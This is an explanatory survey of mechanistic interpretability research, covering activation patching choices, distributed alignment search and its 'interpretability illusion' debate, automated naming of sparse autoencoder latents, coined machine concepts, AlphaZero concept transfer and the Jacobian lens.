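Zhang and Nanda searched for the same heads with different setups. They corrupted the second "John" either by replacing it with "Mary" or by adding random noise to its vector, and measured the effect with either the probability of the right answer or the logit difference. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. This table shows how many heads of each class they detected:

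| Corruption | Metric | Name movers (of 3) | Duplicate token (of 2) | S-inhibition (of 4) | Negative name movers (of 2) | Induction (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other name | Probability | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise | Probability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Other name | Logit difference | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Zhang and Nanda found at most one of the three name movers with any setup, which they attributed to the token they had corrupted. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes which of the two names is correct, so patching mostly finds heads that carry this information. When they instead changed the two names in the opening clause, patching tested for heads that process the names themselves, and they found all three name movers with almost every setup.

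One negative name mover is missing from the first row because of the metric. Replacing the name had already reduced the probability of the original answer to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. A head had to score below −0.027 to be detected, and this one scored −0.022. Logit differences have no such floor, and the head was easy to detect with them.

Noise can also put the network into states that never occur with real text. The name movers normally give 0.58 of their attention to the right name, but with noise they gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' activations brought back the full logit difference after the name was changed, but only about half of it after noise was added. Zhang and Nanda recommend changing the name instead of adding noise where possible.

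The replacement value matters even when a researcher only wants to switch a head off. Wang and colleagues did this by replacing the head's output with its average over sentences with three different names. In ordinary sentences from the task, one name always occurs twice, so an average over those would still have signalled a repeated name. A head that only provided this signal would then have looked useless.

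For factual recall, the setup even affects where in the network the facts seem to be. Earlier researchers used noise on GPT-2 XL and concluded that perceptrons in the early and middle layers contribute most to recall. Zhang and Nanda saw the same peak, around layer 16, when they used noise, but it almost disappeared when they replaced one landmark with another. The earlier researchers had also patched several neighbouring layers together. With five layers at a time, the peak was 1.75 times as high as the sum of the layers' separate effects, so part of it came from the layers acting together.

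Changing the setup may also produce two circuits that do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the input text while keeping the task fixed in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and found circuits that had different components but were functionally interchangeable. A researcher who named the components of each circuit would have had two sets of names for one mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) instead varied seven choices in the analysis, and its circuits were not interchangeable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing some examples of a concept with equivalent ones can change the circuit substantially, and proposes a method with stability guarantees.

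### Looking for a variable with a name

Patching whole heads or neurons can miss information that is spread across several of them. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which patches a subspace instead. The researcher writes a causal model, a small program with named variables that solves the same task as the network. The search then looks for a subspace that behaves like one of these variables. If it succeeds, swapping the subspace's value between two runs of the network changes the output in the same way as swapping the variable's value between two runs of the program.

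For one variable, the swap is

h* = R⁻¹[P₀R h(base) + P₁R h(source)]

Here h(base) is the activation that the researcher changes, and h(source) is the one that supplies the new value. R rotates the activation space. P₁ then keeps only the coordinates assigned to the variable, and P₀ keeps only the others. R⁻¹ rotates the result back. Training adjusts R so that the network's outputs after swaps match the program's as often as possible, and leaves the network unchanged. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the two outputs match.

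Geiger and colleagues illustrate the need for a rotation with a tiny network that computes "p and q". Its hidden values are

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four inputs. Suppose a researcher thinks that h₁ stores p, and copies h₁ from a run with p = 1 and q = 1 into a run with p = 0 and q = 1. The program with p changed to 1 would answer "true". In the network, h₁ + h₂ is now 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so it answers "false". But the hidden values are just p and q rotated by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates them back, swaps the first coordinate and restores the rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the network answers "true". The variable was there all along, but not in a single neuron.

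Geiger and colleagues next trained a network to classify whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that both contained equal objects or both contained unequal ones. Their program had one variable for "the first pair is equal" and another for "the second pair is equal". Distributed alignment search reached 100% accuracy in the first layer, while a search over groups of neurons reached at most 60%. The method can also reject a hypothesis, since a rival program with a variable for the identity of the first object scored about 50%, no better than chance.

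Their second experiment shows that even perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee the right name. They used a BERT language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A variable for whether one word entails the other matched a subspace with 100% accuracy. But with another rotation, they could split this subspace almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. Swapping the subspace therefore replaced both words, and the rest of the network could compute the entailment from them. In the network for pairs of objects, the same attempt to split the subspace failed, which supports the name "equal" there.

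To find the mistake, the researchers had to think of word identity as an alternative and test it. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) automates one part of the search by learning the size of each variable's subspace, but researchers still have to write the causal models.

### Pathways that the model doesn't normally use

Swapping a subspace can also have the expected effect for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) are (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. x reaches the output through h₃. The value h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is always 0.

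Patching along a direction v of length 1 gives

h* = h(base) + [v·h(source) − v·h(base)]v

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Patching along h₃ changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. Patching along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ changes them to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5. The inputs differ in h₁, which the output ignores, and the second patch uses that difference to activate h₂, which is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

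They then looked for it in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search to train two directions to carry the order of the two names, one in a perceptron and one in the residual stream. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this perceptron. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% means that, on average, the model has no preference between the two names.

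| What they patched | Perceptron in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part is the part that later computations can't read. For the residual stream, the researchers approximated it as the part that the name movers can't read. In the perceptron, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part, and patching the whole activation slightly helped the model give the right answer. Neither was true of the residual stream, so distributed alignment search can also find directions that the model uses.

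Such illusions can easily arise in perceptrons. This one has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space are disconnected from its output. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the perceptron's weights with random numbers.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". In their view, the results it describes are discoveries about how information is distributed across a network, and the copying network contains more than one way of copying. Makelov and colleagues had conceded that neither the illusory direction nor h₃ is privileged in the copying network, since rotating its hidden values makes the two trade places. But they argue that this doesn't carry over to GPT-2, where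 such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components.

Wu and colleagues also argue that h₃ itself would fail the check in the second row of the table. Removing the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They patch with this shortened vector and get an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line the vector spans, which means rescaling it to length 1, and the output is then 5. The illusory direction also passes the rescaled check, because the copying network has only one output, so removing the disconnected part of either direction leaves the same line. The check can be informative only in a network with more outputs, such as GPT-2's perceptron.

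A further objection concerns the metric. Patching the perceptron's direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that the other metric, the reduction in logit difference, would count a drop in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 as a reduction of about 50%. But GPT-2 starts with a much stronger preference than in that example. It typically assigns the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one, and reducing the logit difference by 46.7% lowers that ratio to about 6.5. Makelov and colleagues note that three components with such an effect would be enough to change the answer.

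Counting only changed answers can also hide partial contributions. Wu and colleagues looked for the order of the names in individual heads of layer 8, which include two of the S-inhibition heads. Every head scored 0%, while the whole residual stream after that layer scored about 70%. They concluded that the information is spread across many heads, although a head that shifted the model only partway toward a different answer would also score 0%.

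Both groups think the perceptron contributes little information about the order of the names, but they disagree about whether a careful researcher would have been misled. Wu and colleagues' objection is stronger for factual recall, where Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction trained this way only has to produce one particular answer, so it needn't represent anything more general.

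### Matching any network to any algorithm

A rotation is a linear map, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction, the theory behind distributed alignment search, requires one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, a perfect match exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

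- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The assumptions are fairly weak, and the reason they are enough is roughly as follows. If every input has its own activation, an unrestricted map can identify the input from the activation and compute the value of any variable in the algorithm. When the researcher swaps a variable, the map can compute the algorithm's new answer and select an activation that leads to it. Because the map itself computes the algorithm, the match is not evidence of how the network solves the task.

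Sutter and colleagues tested this using invertible neural networks as nonlinear maps. Their algorithm for the indirect-object task had one variable, which encoded whether the names appear in the pattern "A, B, A, B" or "A, B, B, A". The nonlinear maps matched this algorithm almost perfectly to Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. With linear maps, the match for a 410-million-parameter model became nearly perfect only as the model learned the task.

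Nonlinear maps also made it harder to locate a variable. On the task with pairs of objects, accuracy with linear maps fell sharply in the third layer, so a researcher would have placed the equality variables earlier in the network. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers.

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that training can find it. In the same experiments, nonlinear maps scored about 50% for the variable that stores the first object's identity. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their maps, since the information seemed to be in the network.

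Researchers can make the test informative again by restricting the map and comparing the result with an untrained network's. Geiger and colleagues had already run this comparison for rotations. Accuracy stayed at chance for small random networks but rose for very wide ones, so rotations reduce the problem without removing it. Restricting the map to rotations also assumes that networks store variables linearly, and a rotation may miss a variable stored nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that nobody had yet found a nonlinear causal variable in a pretrained language model, but researchers who mostly search with linear maps would be unlikely to find one.

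*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can fail in trained networks too. A parasite feature links causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable in the researcher's causal model. In one experiment, a map somewhat more flexible than a rotation let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. A researcher testing for grammatical number could easily have labeled the result "grammatical number". The paper still recommends flexible maps when simple ones fail, because the real variable may be encoded nonlinearly.

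### Counting the explanations of a small network

Researchers can also get conflicting explanations without such powerful maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exactly one of p and q is true". They assumed every feature is either true or false, and accepted only explanations with perfect scores on the field's usual criteria.

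They first listed every part of the network that gave the right answers on its own, then looked for logic gates, such as "and" and "or", that fitted the neurons' activations. Many parts qualified, and each had several valid interpretations. They then started from algorithms instead and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables under every swap. They tried only two algorithms, and both matched perfectly in more than one place.

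The algorithm a researcher chooses can affect the name they give a group of neurons. "Exactly one of p and q is true" can be computed as "p or q, but not both" or as "p without q, or q without p". These give the same answers but have different intermediate steps, so a researcher using the first might call a group of neurons "both", while one using the second might call the same group "p without q".

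*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that the number of valid explanations in these experiments grew dramatically with the size of the network, although one might expect fewer to survive in a larger network with more varied inputs. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that even exact agreement between two models under corresponding interventions doesn't determine where the network represents each variable. To determine that, researchers have to require that each variable has its own separate block.

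Further interventions can rule out some explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which nodes A and B both copy the input, and the output is "A or B". A alone gives the right answers with B fixed at 0, as does B alone with A fixed at 0, and so do both together. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B. A researcher can break the tie by setting A to 0 when the input is 1. The full network still outputs 1 because of B, while the circuit with only A outputs 0. Setting B to 0 rules out B alone in the same way, so only the circuit with both nodes remains. GPT-2's backup name movers are a real case of such redundancy, and Wang and colleagues found them by disabling the name movers.

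Méloux and colleagues suggest that a researcher who only needs to predict or control a network could accept several explanations. Researchers could also require different kinds of evidence to agree. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also allows for more than one match between a network and a causal model, and uses networks' representations to compare their circuits.

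The amount of ambiguity seems to vary between predictions. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons from three families of pretrained language models and tested every subset of each group on ordinary questions. Alternative subsets that worked were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

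## How does a feature get its name?

Wang and colleagues could name the heads in their circuit by hand because there were only 26. Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the language model Llama 3.1 8B, has about 32,000 latents for each of the model's 32 layers. Each latent is initially identified only by a number, and language models write nearly all the names.

### From examples to a description

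Steven Bills and colleagues introduced the usual procedure in 2023, when they had GPT-4 describe the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. For a latent, it works like this:

1. The researcher runs the model on a large collection of text and records how active the latent is on each token.
2. A language model reads the passages with the highest activations and writes a description, such as "references to coffee".
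3. A language model uses the description to predict the latent's activations on other passages.
4. The researcher scores the description by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Most researchers still start from the passages that activate a feature most strongly, according to *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025). Some add passages that activate it less strongly. The research group Transluce has a language model write several descriptions of each neuron and keeps the one with the best score.

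The score depends on the test passages. Suppose a latent is fully active on words beginning with "coff" and inactive on everything else, and its description is "coffee". If a sample of 1,000 words contains "coffee" 50 times and "coffin" once, the prediction is wrong for one word and the correlation is 0.99. If the sample contains each word 25 times, the correlation is only 0.70, although neither the latent nor its description has changed.

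### One neuron, three meanings

The choice of text can also change the name. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran an early language model on 624,712 sentences from four collections and read the ten sentences in each collection that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia passages began with a date and described historical events, while those from novels described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. A researcher with only one of these collections would have found a clear pattern and named the neuron after it.

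To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern for 80% of neurons, compared with 14% of random sets. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

The annotators also found patterns for 82% of random directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the layout of the activation space, where each collection of sentences occupies its own region and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences in a collection that lie furthest along any direction are therefore likely to have something in common, but what they share can differ from one collection to another.

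Some directions have a more general meaning. The researchers tracked how often particular words appeared as a neuron's activation increased. They found a steady rise or fall for 27.0% of neuron–word pairs in the novels and 22.7% in the Wikipedia passages. The same trend appeared in both collections for 5.9% of pairs, about twice the share expected if the two sets of trends were unrelated. Most trends appeared in only one collection.

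*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that a varied collection of text may avoid the illusion. Its top examples for each neuron came from at least two parts of the Pile, a dataset assembled from many smaller ones. But the paper notes that the illusion could return if a neuron's highest activations all came from one kind of text. Merging collections can also hide a neuron's alternative meanings, so a separate list for each collection is safer. In 62% of Bolukbasi and colleagues' comparisons between two collections, the ranges of the top ten activations didn't overlap, which means one collection would have supplied the entire merged top ten.

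A collection may also contain nothing that activates a latent, in which case the procedure can't name it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that up to 29% of latents in some SAEs for Gemma-2 were "dead" in this sense. They took 1,850 of them and tried 1,600 prompts on each, built from the words that the latent seemed to promote or suppress in the model's output. This activated 62% of the latents in the residual stream and 9.1% of those in the perceptrons. Activating a latent shows that it wasn't really dead, but it doesn't confirm a description of the latent, because with so many attempts some prompts would probably succeed by chance.

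### Coffee and coffins

Even a large collection is of little use if the describing model is given only the strongest examples. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) checked descriptions that OpenAI's o4-mini had written for Llama Scope latents. Some were good. A latent in layer 18 described as "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. Amplifying it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

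Another latent, in layer 29, had the description "references to coffee" but was also active on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and had the model continue a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote about a casket instead of a coffin. The model kept the meaning but changed the word, so this latent has more to do with the letters "coff" than with coffee. Similarly, a latent named for Morocco was active on "morsel" and "morals". Researchers can't find this kind of mistake by looking only at passages about coffee, because the descriptions "coffee" and "words with coff" fit those passages equally well.

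Weak activations also make features harder to name accurately. One latent was described as being about climate change but was active on 96.67% of all tokens. Its strongest activations may concern climate change, and the describing model may not have been given the rest. Another latent was described as being about weight loss and body shaping, but its highest activation was on the marker that opens every text.

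Ronge and colleagues then tested whether descriptions distinguish similar latents. They took five coffee-related latents from layer 18 and wrote ten terms to suit each description, such as "WiFi" for café culture and "Pinot Noir" for wine and coffee. They rescaled the activations to make the latents comparable and added them up for each list. If the descriptions were accurate, each latent should have the highest total on its own list:

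| Description that the terms were chosen for | Total for the matching latent | Highest total for another latent |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 0.48 | 3.38 |
| Mentions of coffee and related terms | 2.02 | 1.81 |
| Coffee and coffee-related experiences | 0.86 | 1.81 |
| Cafés and coffee culture | 4.18 | 2.50 |
| Coffee and its cultural significance | 1.09 | 4.16 |

The matching latent came first on only two lists. Ronge and colleagues conclude that the descriptions don't distinguish the latents. This is slightly too strong, since the café latent was well ahead on its own list. The test also used terms without any surrounding text, which put the "drinks" latent at a disadvantage. In a separate test, that latent didn't respond to the word "coffee" on its own but did respond to what followed "cup of" or "drank", including poison. A better description might be "things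 people drink", which testing with a list of drinks would not have revealed.

The researchers picked their examples by hand and don't claim they are representative. The examples show that descriptions can fail in these ways, but not how often.

### Naming a latent by its effect

A description based on the inputs that activate a latent may not predict its effect on the output. Huang and colleagues (2023), cited by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, found that neurons described by Bills and colleagues' method often had no causal influence on the concepts in their descriptions. Input and output descriptions can also complement each other. One latent in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' study was most active in passages about competition in business and finance and promoted words about war. Together, these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

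They tested two ways of describing a latent by its output. Vocabulary projection takes the latent's dictionary entry v and treats it as if it were the model's final activation:

logits = W × LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is the model's last rescaling step, and W is the matrix that converts the result into a score, or logit, for each token. A language model then describes the latent from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. The other method, token change, amplifies the latent while the model reads 32 random pieces of text, then uses the tokens whose logits change most.

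The researchers compared these descriptions with the usual ones on about 12,000 latents and neurons from four models. To test a description of inputs, they had a language model write five sentences that should activate the latent and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the latent's average activation was higher on the first five. To test a description of outputs, they had the model containing the latent generate text with that latent amplified, and again with each of two random latents amplified. A judge then had to pick the text that matched the description.

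Descriptions based on activating passages did better on the input test, and those based on outputs did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining all three sources of evidence usually beat any single one on both tests. Descriptions written from all the raw evidence at once generally did better on the input test, while separate descriptions joined end to end did best on the output test. Asking a language model to summarise the separate descriptions gave worse results than either method. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to write all the descriptions, so their results don't show how much the choice of model matters.

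They also compared input-based and output-based descriptions by hand for 100 latents, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two were similar for 41% of latents. For 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23%, the output-based description was more general. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. For one latent in this last group, the input-based description was about notable places, organisations and events, while the output-based one was about self-reflection and purpose. Both descriptions may be partly right, but the tests are too lenient to establish whether they are. If a latent responded to some of the sentences at random, an irrelevant description would pass the input test about half the time, and a judge who guessed would pass it on the output test a third of the time.

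*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) explains that a score based on how closely a latent's activation tracks a behaviour doesn't determine how much the output will change when a researcher edits the latent. Ordinary prompts vary the activations only in certain ways, and in the paper's experiments the typical edit lay almost entirely outside that variation.

Output-based names have a further problem if a latent's effect changes with the context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether latents in Gemma-2-2B have consistent effects that a name could describe. They removed the same latent in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits, but they didn't compare these changes with the latents' descriptions.

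The latents rarely pushed the logits in one consistent direction. The researchers first looked at latents selected for their role in recalling which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 with enough data, only 25 had a consistent direction. Depending on the type of SAE, between 14% and 36% had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. The researchers then looked at latents that were active when the model copied a word from the prompt, applied a made-up rule or did a similar task. Only 3 of these 239 latents had a single direction.

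These latents still mattered in a task where the model had to match words to arbitrary labels. Removing nine latents together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing randomly chosen similar latents left it at 93.6% on average. Hoang and colleagues suggest that such latents support an operation whose result depends on the prompt. For example, copying "apple" and copying "car" raise the logits of different words. If a latent adds 1 to the logit of whichever word the model has to copy, then over 32 prompts with 32 different words, the average increase for each word is only about 0.03. A list of promoted words would therefore miss the latent's function, which a researcher could describe as "copying".

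### Inventing a word

Existing words may not fit some features. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines have different concepts and that researchers should coin new words for them. They cite the "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI researchers reported in 2017, which tracks fairly well whether a text is positive or negative. Calling it sentiment-M, with M for "machine", would remind researchers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways they haven't yet worked out.

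Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that a long enough description in ordinary words may be able to cover any concept, but they think relying on such descriptions would be impractical. Without the word "house", people would have to repeat a description every time they mentioned a house, and they couldn't form words like "houseboat".

One method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the vector that represents it. Each training example is a request containing the new word, with one response to prefer and one to avoid. In two of the three experiments, people used a new word to teach the model a concept. One word made Gemma much better at meeting requirements for long answers, and another made its answers more varied. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7 when asked for a number from 1 to 9, so even 100 attempts had only about a 20% chance of including a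 randomly chosen number. The new word raised this chance substantially.

Only the third experiment used a new word to communicate from machine to human. Gemma rated several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained a word, good-M, on the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" good-M, Gemma refused, which fits the low ratings it often gave refusals. Gemma gave "extremely" good-M answers an average rating of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good-M answers. The word helped the researchers learn something about Gemma's preferences, but they already knew they were looking for the model's idea of a good answer and had its ratings to train on.

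In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked the model what its new words meant. They trained words for seven concepts, including flattery, short answers and wrong answers, on Gemma-3-4B-IT. They then put the model's own definition in place of the new word and measured how much of the difference between ordinary answers and the training examples it reproduced:

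(score with the definition − ordinary score) / (training score − ordinary score)

The new words averaged 92%. Definitions that another model compiled from Gemma's answers to twelve questions averaged 83%, and the first synonym Gemma gave averaged 25%.

"Lack" was one synonym for a word that meant single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's median length from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it affects the models in a way people wouldn't expect from its meaning.

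Many of the other synonyms may reflect the training setup more than the concept. The researchers initialized each new word's vector with the vector of an existing word. For the word that made Gemma use "like" more often, they started from "single", and Gemma's synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". These closed at most 5% of the gap.

A high score doesn't guarantee a correct definition either. The definition for wrong answers scored 127%, more than the new word's 103%. Its instructions to the model included replying with random characters and refusing to engage. Such replies are wrong, but the definition would give a reader little idea that a fluent answer with a false date is wrong too.

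The method can also train a word for a concept that people would find hard to describe. In another experiment, the new word stood for answers that a Gemini model assigned a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 66.7% of the time with the word and 28.1% with five examples instead. The researchers still had to specify the concept, but they could use a measurement instead of a definition.

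### Teaching concepts without names

The chess program AlphaZero learned entirely by playing against itself, so researchers can use it to look for concepts that nobody has specified. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* used probes to show that the program's activations encode many human chess concepts, but probes for known concepts can't find ones that chess players lack.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) started from the program's choices. AlphaZero explores many possible continuations when it picks a move. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had considered, and looked for a sparse vector that gave higher values to the activations along the preferred continuation. They treated each vector as a candidate concept, and used positions where it favoured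 AlphaZero's plan as examples of that concept.

The researchers then filtered the candidates in two steps, which left fewer than 2% of them. They first checked whether a concept's examples could teach it to a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in such positions. Requiring a suitable student eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only concepts that they could reconstruct better from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

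Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of these concepts. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
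| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Results improved for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because scores change by whole puzzles, and this pattern of gains and losses then implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement is probably still more than chance, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests.

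It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. The later puzzles may have been easier, and seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have encouraged the grandmasters to consider stranger moves. When the student was a computer program, the researchers could compare training on a concept's examples with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they had no comparable control for the grandmasters.

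In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The weakness later justified giving up the queen. In another puzzle for the same concept, a slow queen move prepared an unusual pawn sacrifice. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

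Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for strategic and defensive purposes, often by improving the placement of pieces. They warn that this description may not fully capture the concept, and they acknowledge that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. The description would also fit many ordinary chess games. The vector precisely determines which positions belong together, but neither the researchers nor the grandmasters could turn it into a definition another player could use to recognise a new example.

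## What changes when a tool reads activations out as words?

With an SAE or activation patching, researchers find a structure first and name it afterwards. Two methods that Anthropic researchers published in 2026 combine these steps. The Jacobian lens turns an activation into a ranked list of tokens, and a natural language autoencoder turns it into a few short paragraphs. Researchers don't have to write a description, but each tool's design affects which words it can produce.

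### The Jacobian lens

The simplest way to turn an activation into words is the logit lens. It applies vocabulary projection, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues used on dictionary entries, to an activation h from the middle of a model:

scores = W × norm(h)

As before, norm is the model's last rescaling step and W turns the result into token scores. The logit lens works well near the end of the model, where the remaining layers change the activations very little. In earlier layers, the same concept may have a different direction, and the logit lens doesn't correct for that.

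Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, added a correction. They measured how a small change to the activation at layer ℓ and position t changes the final activation at that position and at every later position t′. The results form a matrix called a Jacobian, with one entry for each pair of an earlier number and a final number. They averaged these matrices over 1,000 short texts:

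J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) over all texts, all t and all t′ ≥ t

scores = W × norm(J(ℓ) × h(ℓ, t))

If J(ℓ) left every activation unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

Averaging the Jacobian over many texts is meant to separate what an activation makes the model more likely to say in general from its effect in one context. Suppose a direction stands for France. In a text that asks for a capital, a small push along this direction might raise the score of "Paris" by 2. In other texts it might not affect "Paris", but in every text it might raise the score of "France" by 0.5, because the model could mention the country later. The Jacobian from the first text alone would give the direction the label "Paris". Over ten texts, only one of which asks for a capital, the average increase is 0.5 for "France" and 0.2 for "Paris", so the label becomes "France".

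In one example, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. They applied the lens at the token "ook" in "crookedly". The top tokens included "arithmetic" and "math" in the earlier readable layers, then "nine", then "seven", and in the last few layers "edly", which the model wrote next. The model's output contained only the copied sentence, so the intermediate result and the answer were visible only through the lens.

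The choice of lens affects which words appear. The tuned lens, an older alternative, uses a map that researchers train to predict the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues compared all three lenses on a question that requires the model to think of Mars and then answer "red":

| Lens | How it maps an activation to the final layer | Top tokens on the Mars question |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | No change | Fragments such as "vah" until 58% of the way through the model, then "Mars" and "red" |
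| Tuned | Trained to match the output | "red" from 38% of the way through |
| Jacobian | Average effect on the output | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

The tuned lens predicts the output correctly, but a researcher using it could easily conclude that the model never represents Mars. On all six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the Jacobian lens ranked those steps higher than the tuned and logit lenses did, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token.

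The Jacobian lens may not work equally well on every model. *J-Lens* reports a failed replication on GPT-2, in which the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers, even after the number of texts in the average went from 30 to 150. One measure was how highly each lens ranked the correct answer, which is a poor test of a lens meant to show intermediate steps. But the Jacobian lens also did worse on a task where, according to its theory, it should have done better. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with much larger models and leave open how their results depend on model size.

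### What the lens leaves out

The Jacobian lens has one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary, so concepts that take several tokens to write appear in pieces or not at all. "Prompt injection" shows up as "prompt" and "injection". "Blackmail" shows up as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot", so a reader has to guess the rest of the word.

Gurnee and colleagues tried to fill this gap with a template lens for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they had Claude write passages that stop just before the word would naturally appear, then averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages. They subtracted the average for all other words and multiplied the result by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which makes the template a kind of probe. Swapping the Tchaikovsky template with the Beethoven template changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from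 "Russian" to "German". Swapping the Jacobian lens's vectors for the names' first tokens, "tch" and "beeth", didn't change the answer. But the template lens sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and researchers must choose its words in advance.

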